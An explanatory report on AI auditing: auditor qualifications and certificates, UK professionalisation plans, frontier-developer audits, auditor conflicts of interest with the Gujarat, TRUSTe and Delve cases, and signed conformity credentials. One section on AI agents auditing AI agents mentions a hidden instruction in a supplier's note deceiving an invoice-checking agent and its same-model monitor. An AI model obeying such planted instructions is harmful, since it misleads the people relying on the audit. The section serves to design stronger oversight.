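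### Many published audit methods name no auditor

When several people share an audit, it can be unclear who is responsible for the verdict. Davis and colleagues found this problem in a review of "system integration audits", which examine how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. In the CV-ranking tool, one program might extract the text from each CV before a language model scores it. If the first program loses qualifications that applicants list in a second column, the model will score those applicants too low, and an auditor who tests only the model will miss the fault.

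Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on such audits, selected from 4,259, most of which they found by searching six databases in November 2024. More than half named no auditor role. Documents that used the word "auditor" usually didn't give the person's position, qualifications or skills. Nearly two-thirds divided the work among several roles, three on average. Developers took part in 47% of the audits, and nearly three-quarters took an internal approach.

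Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Aerospace has had integration audits since the 1960s. Its external auditors follow a set standard, and those working under the US aviation regulator's certification must complete specific training.

These figures describe research more than the market. About two-thirds of the documents propose an audit method instead of applying an existing one. The search relied on academic databases, so it probably missed much commercial work, and it predates ISO/IEC 42006. Even so, someone who adopts one of these methods will often have to decide without guidance who is fit to use it.

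The documents also show a weakness in what auditors measure. Technical performance was the most common subject, covered in 69% of the documents, but in many of them auditors treated the model's performance as that of the whole system. One document described as an audit of systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, measured only the model. Only 7% covered oversight, meaning who has the authority to make or overrule decisions, such as whether a recruiter may reject a hiring tool's ranking.

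### What auditors need to inspect

The UK government lists five things that auditors and other assurance providers may need to see:

- the requirements that define what the system is for and where its limits lie
- its inputs, such as training data, and its outputs
- the algorithm that generates the model, and the model's parameters
- the arrangements for monitoring, updating and repairing it
- documents describing how the company manages it

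Different services need different amounts of access, from a few documents to the system's inner workings. An auditor of the CV tool who sees only documents could establish that the vendor has a policy of testing for bias. An auditor with past applications and their scores could compare scores between groups, and one with access to the running tool could submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name. The model's parameters might help explain a difference in the scores, but the auditor would not need them to find it.

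Companies often withhold such material to protect commercial secrets, or because they don't appreciate the risks their systems pose. They can also share too much, exposing personal data or weakening their own security. The UK government proposes technical solutions and guidelines on what to share. It mentions a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tested "secure enclaves", protected computing environments where outsiders can evaluate a system while its contents stay confidential.

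Even a willing client may not control everything the auditor needs. Davis and colleagues describe an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, where reliance on outside partners for training data and models limited what the company and its auditors could examine. The auditors of the hiring platform Pymetrics examined only one product because they lacked access to other tools. They also stressed the importance of defining what they were not auditing. An audit report that omits this information will seem to cover more than it does.

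### Personal certificates for AI auditors

Several organisations now examine individual auditors and certify those who pass. PECB and TRECCERT each certify lead auditors of AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* and TRECCERT's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor certification* give their conditions. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers a broader certificate called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified* gives the conditions, and its *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* lists the exam topics.

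| | PECB Lead Auditor | TRECCERT Lead Auditor | ISACA AAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prerequisites | Five years' work, two of them in AI management; 300 hours of auditing | Five years' work, two of them in a relevant field; 400 hours of auditing, excluding purely financial audits | A current qualification in IT auditing, or one in internal auditing or accountancy with an IT focus |
| Examination | Three hours, multiple choice; pass mark 70% | Three hours, 150 multiple-choice questions; pass mark 60% | 90 questions |
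| Keeping it current | 90 hours of audits, training, study or similar every three years | 90 credits every three years | 10 hours of education in AI every year |
| Accredited under ISO/IEC 17024 | Yes, by UKAS | Yes, by ANAB | ISACA's guides mention no accreditation |

The PECB and TRECCERT exams test knowledge of auditing more than of AI. Five of PECB's seven exam subjects concern the audit process. PECB's candidates must explain what machine learning and neural networks are, but the list of competences does not include measuring a model's errors or bias. Audit method accounts for 54% of TRECCERT's exam. ISACA's exam gives 46% to AI operations, including data management, testing techniques and security threats, and only 21% to audit tools and techniques. ISACA can give audit less weight because its candidates already hold an audit or accountancy qualification.

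None of the three certificates requires candidates to show that they can test a working model. PECB checks experience through a CV, details of past jobs and two references, and does not require the 300 audit hours to involve AI. TRECCERT accepts credits in auditing, management systems or AI, so an auditor could go three years without studying any AI and still renew. ISACA is stricter on this, though ten hours a year is not much for a field that changes so quickly.

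Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people, offers some protection against a worthless exam. According to TRECCERT, ANAB, the American accreditation body, checks that a certifier bases its exam on an analysis of the job, runs it securely, treats candidates impartially and requires recertification. But the two accredited schemes have different pass marks and experience requirements, which shows that accreditation does not impose a common level of difficulty.

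A buyer also needs to read the exact title on the certificate. PECB (2026) announced that it was the first body with UKAS accreditation to certify people who implement and audit "AI systems". UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) lists the certificates under AI management, so they are evidence of skill in auditing procedures, not models. The schedule does not include PECB's "Provisional Auditor" certificate, which is offered to people who pass the same exam but have no experience.

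As with certifiers of management systems, accreditation for one subject does not carry over to another. ISACA's general qualification for IT auditors gained accreditation in 2005, according to Help Net Security's *ANSI Accreditation Awarded to CISA and CISM Certifications* (2005), but that accreditation did not cover the AAIA. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists four of its certificates as accredited in *ANAB Accreditation*, but not its AI governance certificate.

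### Britain's plan for a profession

To improve the quality of AI assurance, the UK government considered certifying individual practitioners, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms. It decided to begin with individuals, and named auditing as a possible starting point because auditing is relatively mature and independent checks are especially important.

The government objected to certifying methods mainly because experts had not yet agreed on the best ones. Certifying a particular kind of bias audit could imply a consensus that does not exist and discourage firms from improving the method. Certification can also be slow and expensive. The roadmap cites a 2021 survey in which certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for IT product security, took six months to a year on average. The government also found too few standards against which to assess firms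 for accreditation.

These are good reasons to start by testing individual auditors, but an exam cannot show whether their firm allows too little time for the audit or wants to please the client.

In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium. It will run for an initial year, led by BCS, the professional body for IT, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the results due in that year, including a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and a statement of the information that assurance providers need from clients. If the consortium keeps to its schedule, Britain should therefore have its first professional standards for AI assurance by about mid-2027. At the launch, the trade association techUK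 wrote in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that the industry had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards.

Some of the organisations writing these standards have a commercial interest in them. BSI sells certification, and techUK leads an advisory group that represents companies building, buying and using AI. They know the work, but they would benefit from requirements that their staff can already meet. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, is also a member and may push for stricter requirements.

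### Auditing the developers of the most capable models

An audit of a leading AI developer needs a wider range of expertise and more access than an audit of a hiring tool. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for auditing developers of "frontier" AI, which it defines as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best available. The audits would cover deliberate misuse (such as cyberattacks), unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including unreleased models that it uses internally.

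Few organisations could cover all of this alone, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia. They also want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, unlike in the EU's audits of large online platforms.

#### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on what the company tells them and examine more of its systems, processes and risks.

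AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access to non-public information and a broader assessment of risks across the company. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

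The access an auditor needs depends on the audit's scope and level of assurance. It may include the inner workings of models, training processes, records of governance and of how the company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff. Suppose a developer claims to test every model for hacking ability before its employees use it. At low assurance, an auditor might read the company's test reports and repeat some tests on one model. An auditor with more access could interview the testers and read the records of decisions to approve models. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to establish that no untested model existed, perhaps by checking whether the declared training runs account for all the computing power the company used.

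Developers currently grant auditors access mostly through individual contracts whose terms rarely become public. They can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published. Two assessments by the same experts can therefore differ greatly in value, and outsiders may be unable to tell. Published assurance levels would help if someone checked whether auditors assign them honestly.

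#### Who would test these auditors

Brundage and colleagues want AI evaluation organisations to set up an accreditation programme for frontier auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities. An organisation could then qualify to audit protection against model theft, for example, without qualifying to judge whether a model might encourage self-harm. Such endorsements would be more precise than a general certificate in AI auditing, which covers many subjects superficially.

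They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The new body would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Separately, AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would pay for published assessments of audit quality. These could expose poor work, as the New York State Comptroller's review did.

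The argument for a private body is that governments may lack the expertise and speed to set standards for frontier AI on their own. But finding independent people to run it is difficult, because most experts who could judge an audit of a frontier developer either might perform such audits themselves or work for the developers. Contributors to the proposal include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, and of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has its own certification standard. Government approval of the standards would limit self-interest only if the government had independent experts to review them.

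#### A reasoned report instead of a pass

In the proposed audits, auditors would compare a company's practices with its own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. They would then write a report stating the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and any recommendations. The company's board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, while the public might see a redacted version.

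A certificate works best where experts agree on what counts as a pass. They have not agreed on how much evidence is enough to show that a frontier model is safe, so two competent auditors could examine the same company and reach different conclusions. If other experts can read both auditors' reasoning, they can look for the source of the disagreement, such as a test that one auditor trusted and the other did not.

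## How reliable are auditors who are paid by the companies they audit?

An auditor with the right skills and full access may still have a reason to report something false. In most audits, the company being audited chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. Suppose a certifier finds that the CV-ranking tool marks down women. The vendor may go to a more lenient competitor if the certifier refuses the certificate. If the tool passes, the vendor and the certifier both keep their income, but the tool continues to harm applicants, who never learn why they weren't called.

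A certifier also risks losing its reputation, and perhaps an accreditation or licence, but only if somebody finds out that a certificate was wrong. To measure how often auditors give false reports, researchers likewise need to know the truth from another source. The best study that did this was of factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditors visit three times, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and send their readings to the regulator.

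Audit teams needed science or engineering degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban a firm for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

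The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, from a central fund instead of from the plant.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
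- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

The other plants went on hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-measured pollution at some of these plants too, without telling the auditors in advance. The approximate results were:

| | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | Difference |
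|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditors | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Plants under the new rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Auditors working for the plants often reported figures just under the limit. For airborne particles, they placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The re-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution at the plants that were not paying them, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme.

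About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which mostly reserved closures and power cuts for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit was unlikely to face either if its auditor reported honestly.

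Because the researchers changed several things at once, they could not tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had an effect of their own. The study also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking.

### What could carry over to AI audits

Re-checking an audit requires something that two people can measure in the same way. In a New York bias audit, a second auditor can recompute the impact ratios from the same data. The second auditor could also submit the same test CVs to the tool, if the vendor had kept the version that the first auditor examined. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company's risk assessment is adequate. If their pay depended on matching the re-check, they would have a reason to guess what a colleague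 would say rather than report their own judgment.

Random assignment requires a supply of qualified firms with no ties to the client. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment. Far fewer organisations could audit the developer of a leading AI model, and some of them work with its competitors. A single flat fee would also be hard to set, because AI systems differ more than textile plants do. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, which would suit complex AI systems.

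Honest audit reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator punished the worst plants. New York's law sets no passing score for hiring tools, so more honest audits there might change little besides the published figures.

### Privacy seals and the companies that want them

Gujarat required plants to be audited. When certificates are voluntary, the companies most eager to get one may be those that customers have most reason to distrust, a problem economists call adverse selection. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for it among websites with privacy seals. The best-known seal came from the certifier TRUSTe, which charged websites up to $7,999 a year.

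A seal is a good sign only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

**P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)**

To test this, Edelman needed a measure of trustworthiness independent of the certifier, and used ratings by SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a new email address in each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware.

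Edelman compared about half a million popular sites. Of the 924 with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for each site's traffic and type. It also appeared among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better, with three untrustworthy sites out of 287. Edelman credits its more detailed evaluation of applicants, which also made the program slow. But three sites are too few to establish much. When the comparison covers only sites with forms or downloads, the estimate for BBBOnLine turns negative but is not statistically significant.

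TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusions of an early version of Edelman's study, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. This does not refute Edelman, because a certifier that turns away 12% of applicants can still end up with a bad group of certified companies if enough bad companies apply.

A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. The rules for TRUSTe's website seal did not limit how many emails a site could send or restrict its software downloads, so a site could follow them all and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, acknowledges the mismatch but argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good business practice. For those visitors, the seal was misleading even if TRUSTe had applied its rules correctly.

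Edelman also found signs of decline over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman applied later ratings to old membership lists, which assumes the sites had not changed. This pattern would arise if respectable early members gave the seal its good name and less respectable companies then bought it.

Voluntary certificates for AI carry the same risk. A vendor whose hiring tool is already popular and well regarded may not seek one, while a vendor facing awkward questions from customers has a strong reason to pay for one.

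### The case against TRUSTe

In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 annual re-certifications between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe's website had stated that it re-certified every company with a seal each year. Visitors to these companies' sites could not tell from the seal whether TRUSTe had done that year's review. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe let clients continue to describe it as a non-profit after it became for-profit in 2008.

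TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing. It said the missed reviews amounted to less than 10% of its re-certifications in those years, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

In March 2015, the FTC (2015) approved the final order, which bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process and required it to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* reports that advocacy groups considered the payment far too low to deter future violations. The FTC replied that it reflected a significant portion of what clients had paid TRUSTe for the missing reviews.

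The advocacy groups had the better argument. A certifier that forfeits only part of its fee when caught skipping reviews, and nothing otherwise, still profits from skipping them. The threat of penalties of up to $16,000 for each violation of the order was a stronger deterrent, but it applied only after TRUSTe had been caught once.

### The accusations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up, sold software that used AI to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other attestations. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), it had been valued at $300 million and had joined Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator.

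In March 2026, an anonymous accuser called DeepDelver published *Delve*, a long post about the company of the same name. DeepDelver alleged that Delve gave clients fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place. The post also alleged that Delve wrote the conclusions that independent auditors were supposed to reach, and that the auditors signed them. It described the supposedly American auditors as Indian "certification mills" operating through shell companies in the United States.

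The best-known allegation is that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing* describes a narrower finding, that 493 of the reports contained the same string of text. Analytics Drift calls the reports "99.8% identical", but 493 is 99.8% of 494, so this figure may be the share of reports that contained the string.

Inc. reports that Delve disputed the accusations and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Templates could well explain shared wording, since much of a SOC 2 report is conventional, but not identical test results for companies with different systems, or conclusions written before an auditor had seen any evidence. An investigator would have to compare the auditors' working papers with the clients' records to settle the matter.

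Y Combinator dropped Delve, The Tech reports, and several clients announced they were moving to competitors. According to Analytics Drift, regulators had taken no formal action by 4 April 2026. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action. Neither a lawsuit nor an investor's withdrawal establishes that the accusations are true.

Even an honest platform of this kind can create a second conflict of interest. An auditor that gets hundreds of clients through one platform depends on that platform more than on any single client, and could lose them all if it fails too many of them. Peer review may not reveal this, because the reviewer only has to look at one of an accounting firm's SOC 2 examinations and might never compare two clients' reports.

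### Grading independence on three scales

An auditor can also be free of the client's influence and still miss what the client missed. This is a particular danger when auditors use AI agents to examine other AI agents. In a proposal first published in September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three separate scales:

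| Grade | Principal: who controls the auditor? | Substrate: what does the auditor's AI share with the audited AI? | Evidence: how well is it protected against tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The people who run the system | The same model version, safeguards, tools and hosting | It is the system's own account of what it did |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | It comes from logs that the AI provider controls |
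| 2 | An outside firm that the client hires and pays | At most a cloud service | Signatures and outside witnesses expose later changes |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No component that learned from data | Protected hardware also prevents the provider from inventing records |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its grades on the three scales. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that a high grade on one scale cannot make up for a low grade on another, because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weak point.

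The substrate scale rests on a calculation. Suppose the audited system and the auditor's AI each miss a certain kind of fault with probability *p*, and ρ measures how far their misses coincide:

**P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)**

If *p* is 10% and the misses are unrelated (ρ = 0), both miss the fault 1% of the time. If the misses always coincide (ρ = 1), both miss it 10% of the time, and the audit adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

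Their main example is an AI agent that checks a company's invoices against its orders. The company's internal audit team has a second agent, built on the same model family, repeat the checks using the provider's logs. This audit scores 1 for principal, 0 for substrate and 1 for evidence, so its grade is 0. If a hidden instruction in a supplier's note deceived the first agent, it would probably deceive the second too, and an employee with access to the logs could rewrite them without leaving a trace.

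Ghanem and Al-Bander give the EU's notified bodies a 3 on their principal scale, but the provider normally chooses and pays its notified body, which is a 2 by their own definition. The scale also has no grade for assessments that the AI Office arranges, where the Commission picks the body but the provider pays.

The larger weakness is that nobody measured the numbers in the model. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that the internal audit in their example would catch and report 5.9% of the invoice faults that the first agent missed, with a range of 2.0% to 15.7% when they vary two assumptions. They propose planting faults in real agents to measure how many each grade of auditor detects. Their model also leaves out false alarms and any faults that human auditors find on their own.

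The model's assumption that an outside firm paid by its client reports 90% of the faults it catches looks especially doubtful after Gujarat. Auditors paid by their clients there reported only about 35% as many violations as the re-checks found. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because some of those auditors may never have taken the measurements. But if 35% replaces 90% in the model, an outside audit with top grades for substrate and evidence would catch and report about 30% of the hardest faults, down from 77%. An in-house team with the same tools would catch and report 52%, if it reports 60% of what it catches, as the model assumes.

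### What might reduce the conflict, and at what cost

Compulsory rotation of auditors is a popular idea, and three former heads of the US securities regulator supported it for company auditors around 2002. But in Gujarat, a three-year limit did not stop auditors from falsely reporting 29% of readings as compliant, because a plant that had to change firms could pick another lenient one. Rotation may help against auditors who grow too friendly with a client, but it does not change who pays them. It also costs money, because each new auditor has to learn how the client works.

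Governments could carry out the audits themselves, as the AI Act already provides for biometric systems used by the police. Duflo and colleagues did not test this. Gujarat's High Court had introduced private audits because government inspections seemed to be failing. Public AI auditors would need to hire specialists whom technology companies also want, and taxpayers would pay their salaries.

The law could also let people who relied on a false certificate sue the certifier. TRUSTe's terms told users not to rely on its certifications, which shows how little responsibility a certifier may accept voluntarily. Edelman proposed liability for certifiers that fail to take reasonable care, but noted that similar claims against credit rating agencies and accountants had produced mixed results. Certifiers would probably raise their fees to cover insurance. A rejected job applicant would also struggle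 to prove that a careless certificate had caused the rejection.

Edelman's cheaper suggestion was that regulators collect complaints about certified companies or make certifiers publish them. TRUSTe judged complaints about its own members and concluded that none of the 3,416 it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

Central payment has better evidence, but only in combination with random assignment and re-checks. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees alone would have achieved much, because auditors could have kept the extra money without changing how they worked. They tentatively estimate the gross cost of the whole reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300. An AI scheme would also need someone to run the fund, set fees for very different systems and decide which auditors qualify. Companies would reasonably want a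 right to object to an auditor that also works for a competitor.

Re-checks are the easiest remedy to introduce, since clients can still choose and pay their auditors. The New York State Comptroller's review of published bias audits showed how much re-checks can reveal. Tentative evidence from Gujarat also suggests that, after someone had re-checked their work, auditors became more accurate at plants that paid them directly. A regulator can keep the cost down by repeating only a sample of audits, as the colleges did. But Duflo and colleagues expect re-checks alone to have little effect, because a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor business. The regulator would also need the power to bar auditors who fail re-checks, so that a lenient firm risks losing all its clients at once.

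## How is an audit record linked to a credential that others can check?

A regulator that wants to re-check an audit has to find the certificate, identify the audit it is based on and obtain the records. A buyer only needs to know that the certificate is genuine and in force, and that its issuer was authorized to issue it. Public registers already provide some of this information. Digitally signed certificates could provide it faster, and could also link a public certificate to a confidential audit report.

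### What an audit leaves behind

If a certifier audited how the CV-ranking vendor handles personal data, it would produce several records:

| Record | Example | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The offices, staff and processing operations to examine, and the days allowed | The certifier and the vendor |
| Evidence | Interview notes, samples from deletion logs, test results | The certifier |
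| Findings | An audit report that ties each fault to a requirement | The certifier and the vendor |
| Decision | Who granted the certificate, when and why | The certifier and the vendor |
| Certificate | A page or two with the scope and dates | Anyone to whom the vendor shows it |

Very little of this appears on the certificate. A management system certificate gives the client's name and sites, the standard, the activities covered, the certifier, a unique number, and the dates of issue and expiry. It doesn't list the minor faults that the certifier allowed the client to fix later.

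Data protection certificates can reveal more. Malta's Information and Data Protection Commissioner requires the certifier to publish a summary of its evaluation, including the criteria, tests and results. A job applicant could learn from a good summary whether the certifier tested the deletion of old CVs or only read the vendor's policy on it.

The rest stays confidential because ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids a certifier to disclose information about a client without the client's written consent. DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body, concludes from this in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that certifiers may not make audit reports generally accessible. Regulators such as Malta's can see more than the public can.

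Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier keeps a client's records for the current certification cycle and one more full cycle, so the records behind a three-year certificate from 2026 should survive until about 2032. For ten years after a high-risk system goes on the market, the AI Act requires its provider to keep the technical documentation, quality management documents, declaration of conformity and anything a notified body issued. New York's rules require an employer to leave the summary of a bias audit online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

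### What public registers show

| Register | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU list of notified bodies | Each body's identification number and the assessments it may perform | The certificates it has issued |
| EU database of high-risk AI systems | The provider, the system and its purpose, whether it is still on sale, any notified body's certificate, and the declaration of conformity | Technical documentation and test results; AI in regulated products |
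| Europrivacy's registry | Each certificate's holder, certifier and scope | Certificates from other data protection schemes |
| CertSearch, the international database of accredited certificates | The holder, standard, scope, dates and status; the certifier and its accreditation | Audit findings; unaccredited certificates and some accredited ones |

Providers enter their own data in the EU database, so it will offer less outside assurance than its official status suggests. No notified body examines a CV-ranking tool, for example, so the only proof of conformity in its entry will be the vendor's own declaration. Vendors of hiring tools don't have to register until the high-risk rules apply to them in December 2027. Entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control will go into a restricted section that the public can't see.

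Europrivacy intends its registry to prevent forgery. A forger can copy a logo onto a PDF but cannot add an entry to the registry.

CertSearch is the most useful of these registers for checking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), one of the two bodies that Global Accreditation Cooperation replaced, built it. According to IAF (2023), one search shows whether a certificate is valid, whether the certifier is accredited for that standard, and whether the accreditation body belongs to the international recognition arrangement. The database then held about 1.1 million of an estimated 2 million accredited management system certificates.

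Uploading was supposed to become compulsory in October 2024. IAF (2023) requires certifiers to update their data at least once a month, correct errors within two weeks, and keep each certificate's status on the database for at least three years after a decision changes it. Because updates can be a month apart, a certificate can look active for some weeks after the certifier has withdrawn it.

DAkkS does not enforce the uploading rule. It warns German certifiers that publishing client data in a database outside Europe without the client's consent may be unlawful. It considers ISO/IEC 42001 a particularly sensitive certification programme, and for such programmes it wants certifiers to consult the client and the responsible authorities before publishing.

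A match in CertSearch is thus good evidence that a certificate is genuine, but a missing entry is weak evidence that it is false. The certifier may be German, or it may be unaccredited, in which case the database excludes its certificates, according to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification*.

### How a signed credential works

Many certificates still exist only on paper or in electronic formats that software cannot easily process, according to *United Nations publishes first standard on product conformity data*, a notice from NATA, an Australian accreditation body. To check one, a person has to read it and search the right register. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has published a format that lets software do much of this work, described in *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025).

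A verifiable credential is a set of claims with a digital signature. The issuer makes the claims, which concern a subject. A holder keeps the credential and shows it to a verifier. For the CV-ranking tool, the certifier would be the issuer, the vendor the holder and an employer the verifier. The main parts are:

- **issuer**: an identifier for the body that makes the claims
- **credentialSubject**: the subject and the claims about it, for example that it meets a standard
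- **evidence**: optional information about what supports the claims
- **validFrom** and **validUntil**: the dates between which the credential is valid
- **credentialStatus**: where to find out whether the issuer has suspended or revoked it
- **proof**: the signature, which some formats wrap around the whole credential instead

The issuer signs the credential with a private key, a secret number that only the issuer should hold. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes even one character of the credential after signing, the check fails.

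Sporny and colleagues define verification narrowly, as establishing that a credential is an authentic and current statement by its issuer. They state that verification does not establish that the claims are true. The verifier must apply its own rules to decide whether to rely on them. An earlier draft, W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023), explains that the evidence field can help with this decision.

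### The United Nations conformity credential

The most developed adaptation of this format to certificates comes from UN/CEFACT, the UN's centre for trade facilitation and electronic business. Its UN Transparency Protocol is for supply chains. For example, a buyer of batteries could use it to check a manufacturer's claim about carbon emissions. UN/CEFACT's *Conformity Credential* sets out version 0.6.0 of the part of the protocol that replaces a paper certificate.

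The certifier must sign the credential, identify what it assessed and against which standard or regulation, and state whether the result was a pass. It should also include the measured values. The certifier may link to the audit evidence, which it can encrypt. If it includes a link, it should also include a hash of the files, which is a short string computed from their contents that changes if the files change.

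UN/CEFACT's working group decided in August 2026 that version 1.0 will cover products, facilities and organisations but not processes or people, according to the minutes in UN/CEFACT's *Conformity Group*. The chair, Brett Hyland, argued that a process has no verifiable unique identifier, and that a certifier can describe it within the scope of another certificate. This is a problem for data protection, because a GDPR certificate can cover only processing operations. The certifier would have to identify the vendor as the assessed organisation and put the operation in a description. Software that displayed only the organisation would mislead buyers into thinking that the whole company was certified.

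The group also adopted a definition that permits attestations without a pass or fail result, mainly so that certifiers could report carbon figures. This decision suits AI better than the first, because an auditor in New York could use the same kind of attestation to sign a tool's impact ratios.

### A worked example

Suppose an imaginary certifier, CertCo, has audited how HireRank, the vendor, stores and scores CVs. Using the field names in version 0.6.0, with invented values and some fields left out, the credential could look like this:

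| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| issuer | CertCo's identifier, based on its web domain |
| validFrom, validUntil | 1 March 2026, 28 February 2029 |
| id | Certificate DP-2026-041 |
| assessorLevel, attestationType | 3rdParty, certification |
| issuedToParty | HireRank |
| scope | The certification scheme |
| description | Storing and scoring CVs for employers with HireRank 4.2; excludes training the model |
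| assessedOrganisation | HireRank |
| assessmentDate | 10 February 2026 |
| conformance | true |
| authorisation | The name of CertCo's accreditation, with a link to proof of it |
| auditableEvidence: linkURL | The location of the audit report |
| auditableEvidence: hashDigest, hashMethod | 5b1e…c09a, SHA-256 |
| auditableEvidence: encryptionMethod | AES |

CertCo would issue it as follows:

1. CertCo creates a private and a public key, and publishes the public key under an identifier on its own web domain.
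2. The accreditation body confirms that CertCo controls the identifier. It then signs a separate credential that lists what CertCo may certify.
3. After the audit and the decision, CertCo closes the audit report and computes its hash.
4. CertCo fills in the fields, signs the credential and sends it to HireRank.
5. HireRank stores it and gives copies to employers.

An employer would check it like this:

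1. Its software fetches CertCo's public key and checks the signature.
2. The software checks the dates and looks up whether CertCo has suspended or revoked the credential.
3. It opens the accreditation credential and checks that signature too. The identifier in it must match the one that signed the certificate, and the accreditation must cover the scheme.
4. It checks that the accreditation body is on a list that the employer trusts.
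5. A person reads the scope and decides whether it covers what the employer plans to do.

The last step is easy to skip, but it matters most here because this credential does not cover the fairness of the scores. The employer also has to confirm that it is using version 4.2, because a signature on the certificate cannot show that.

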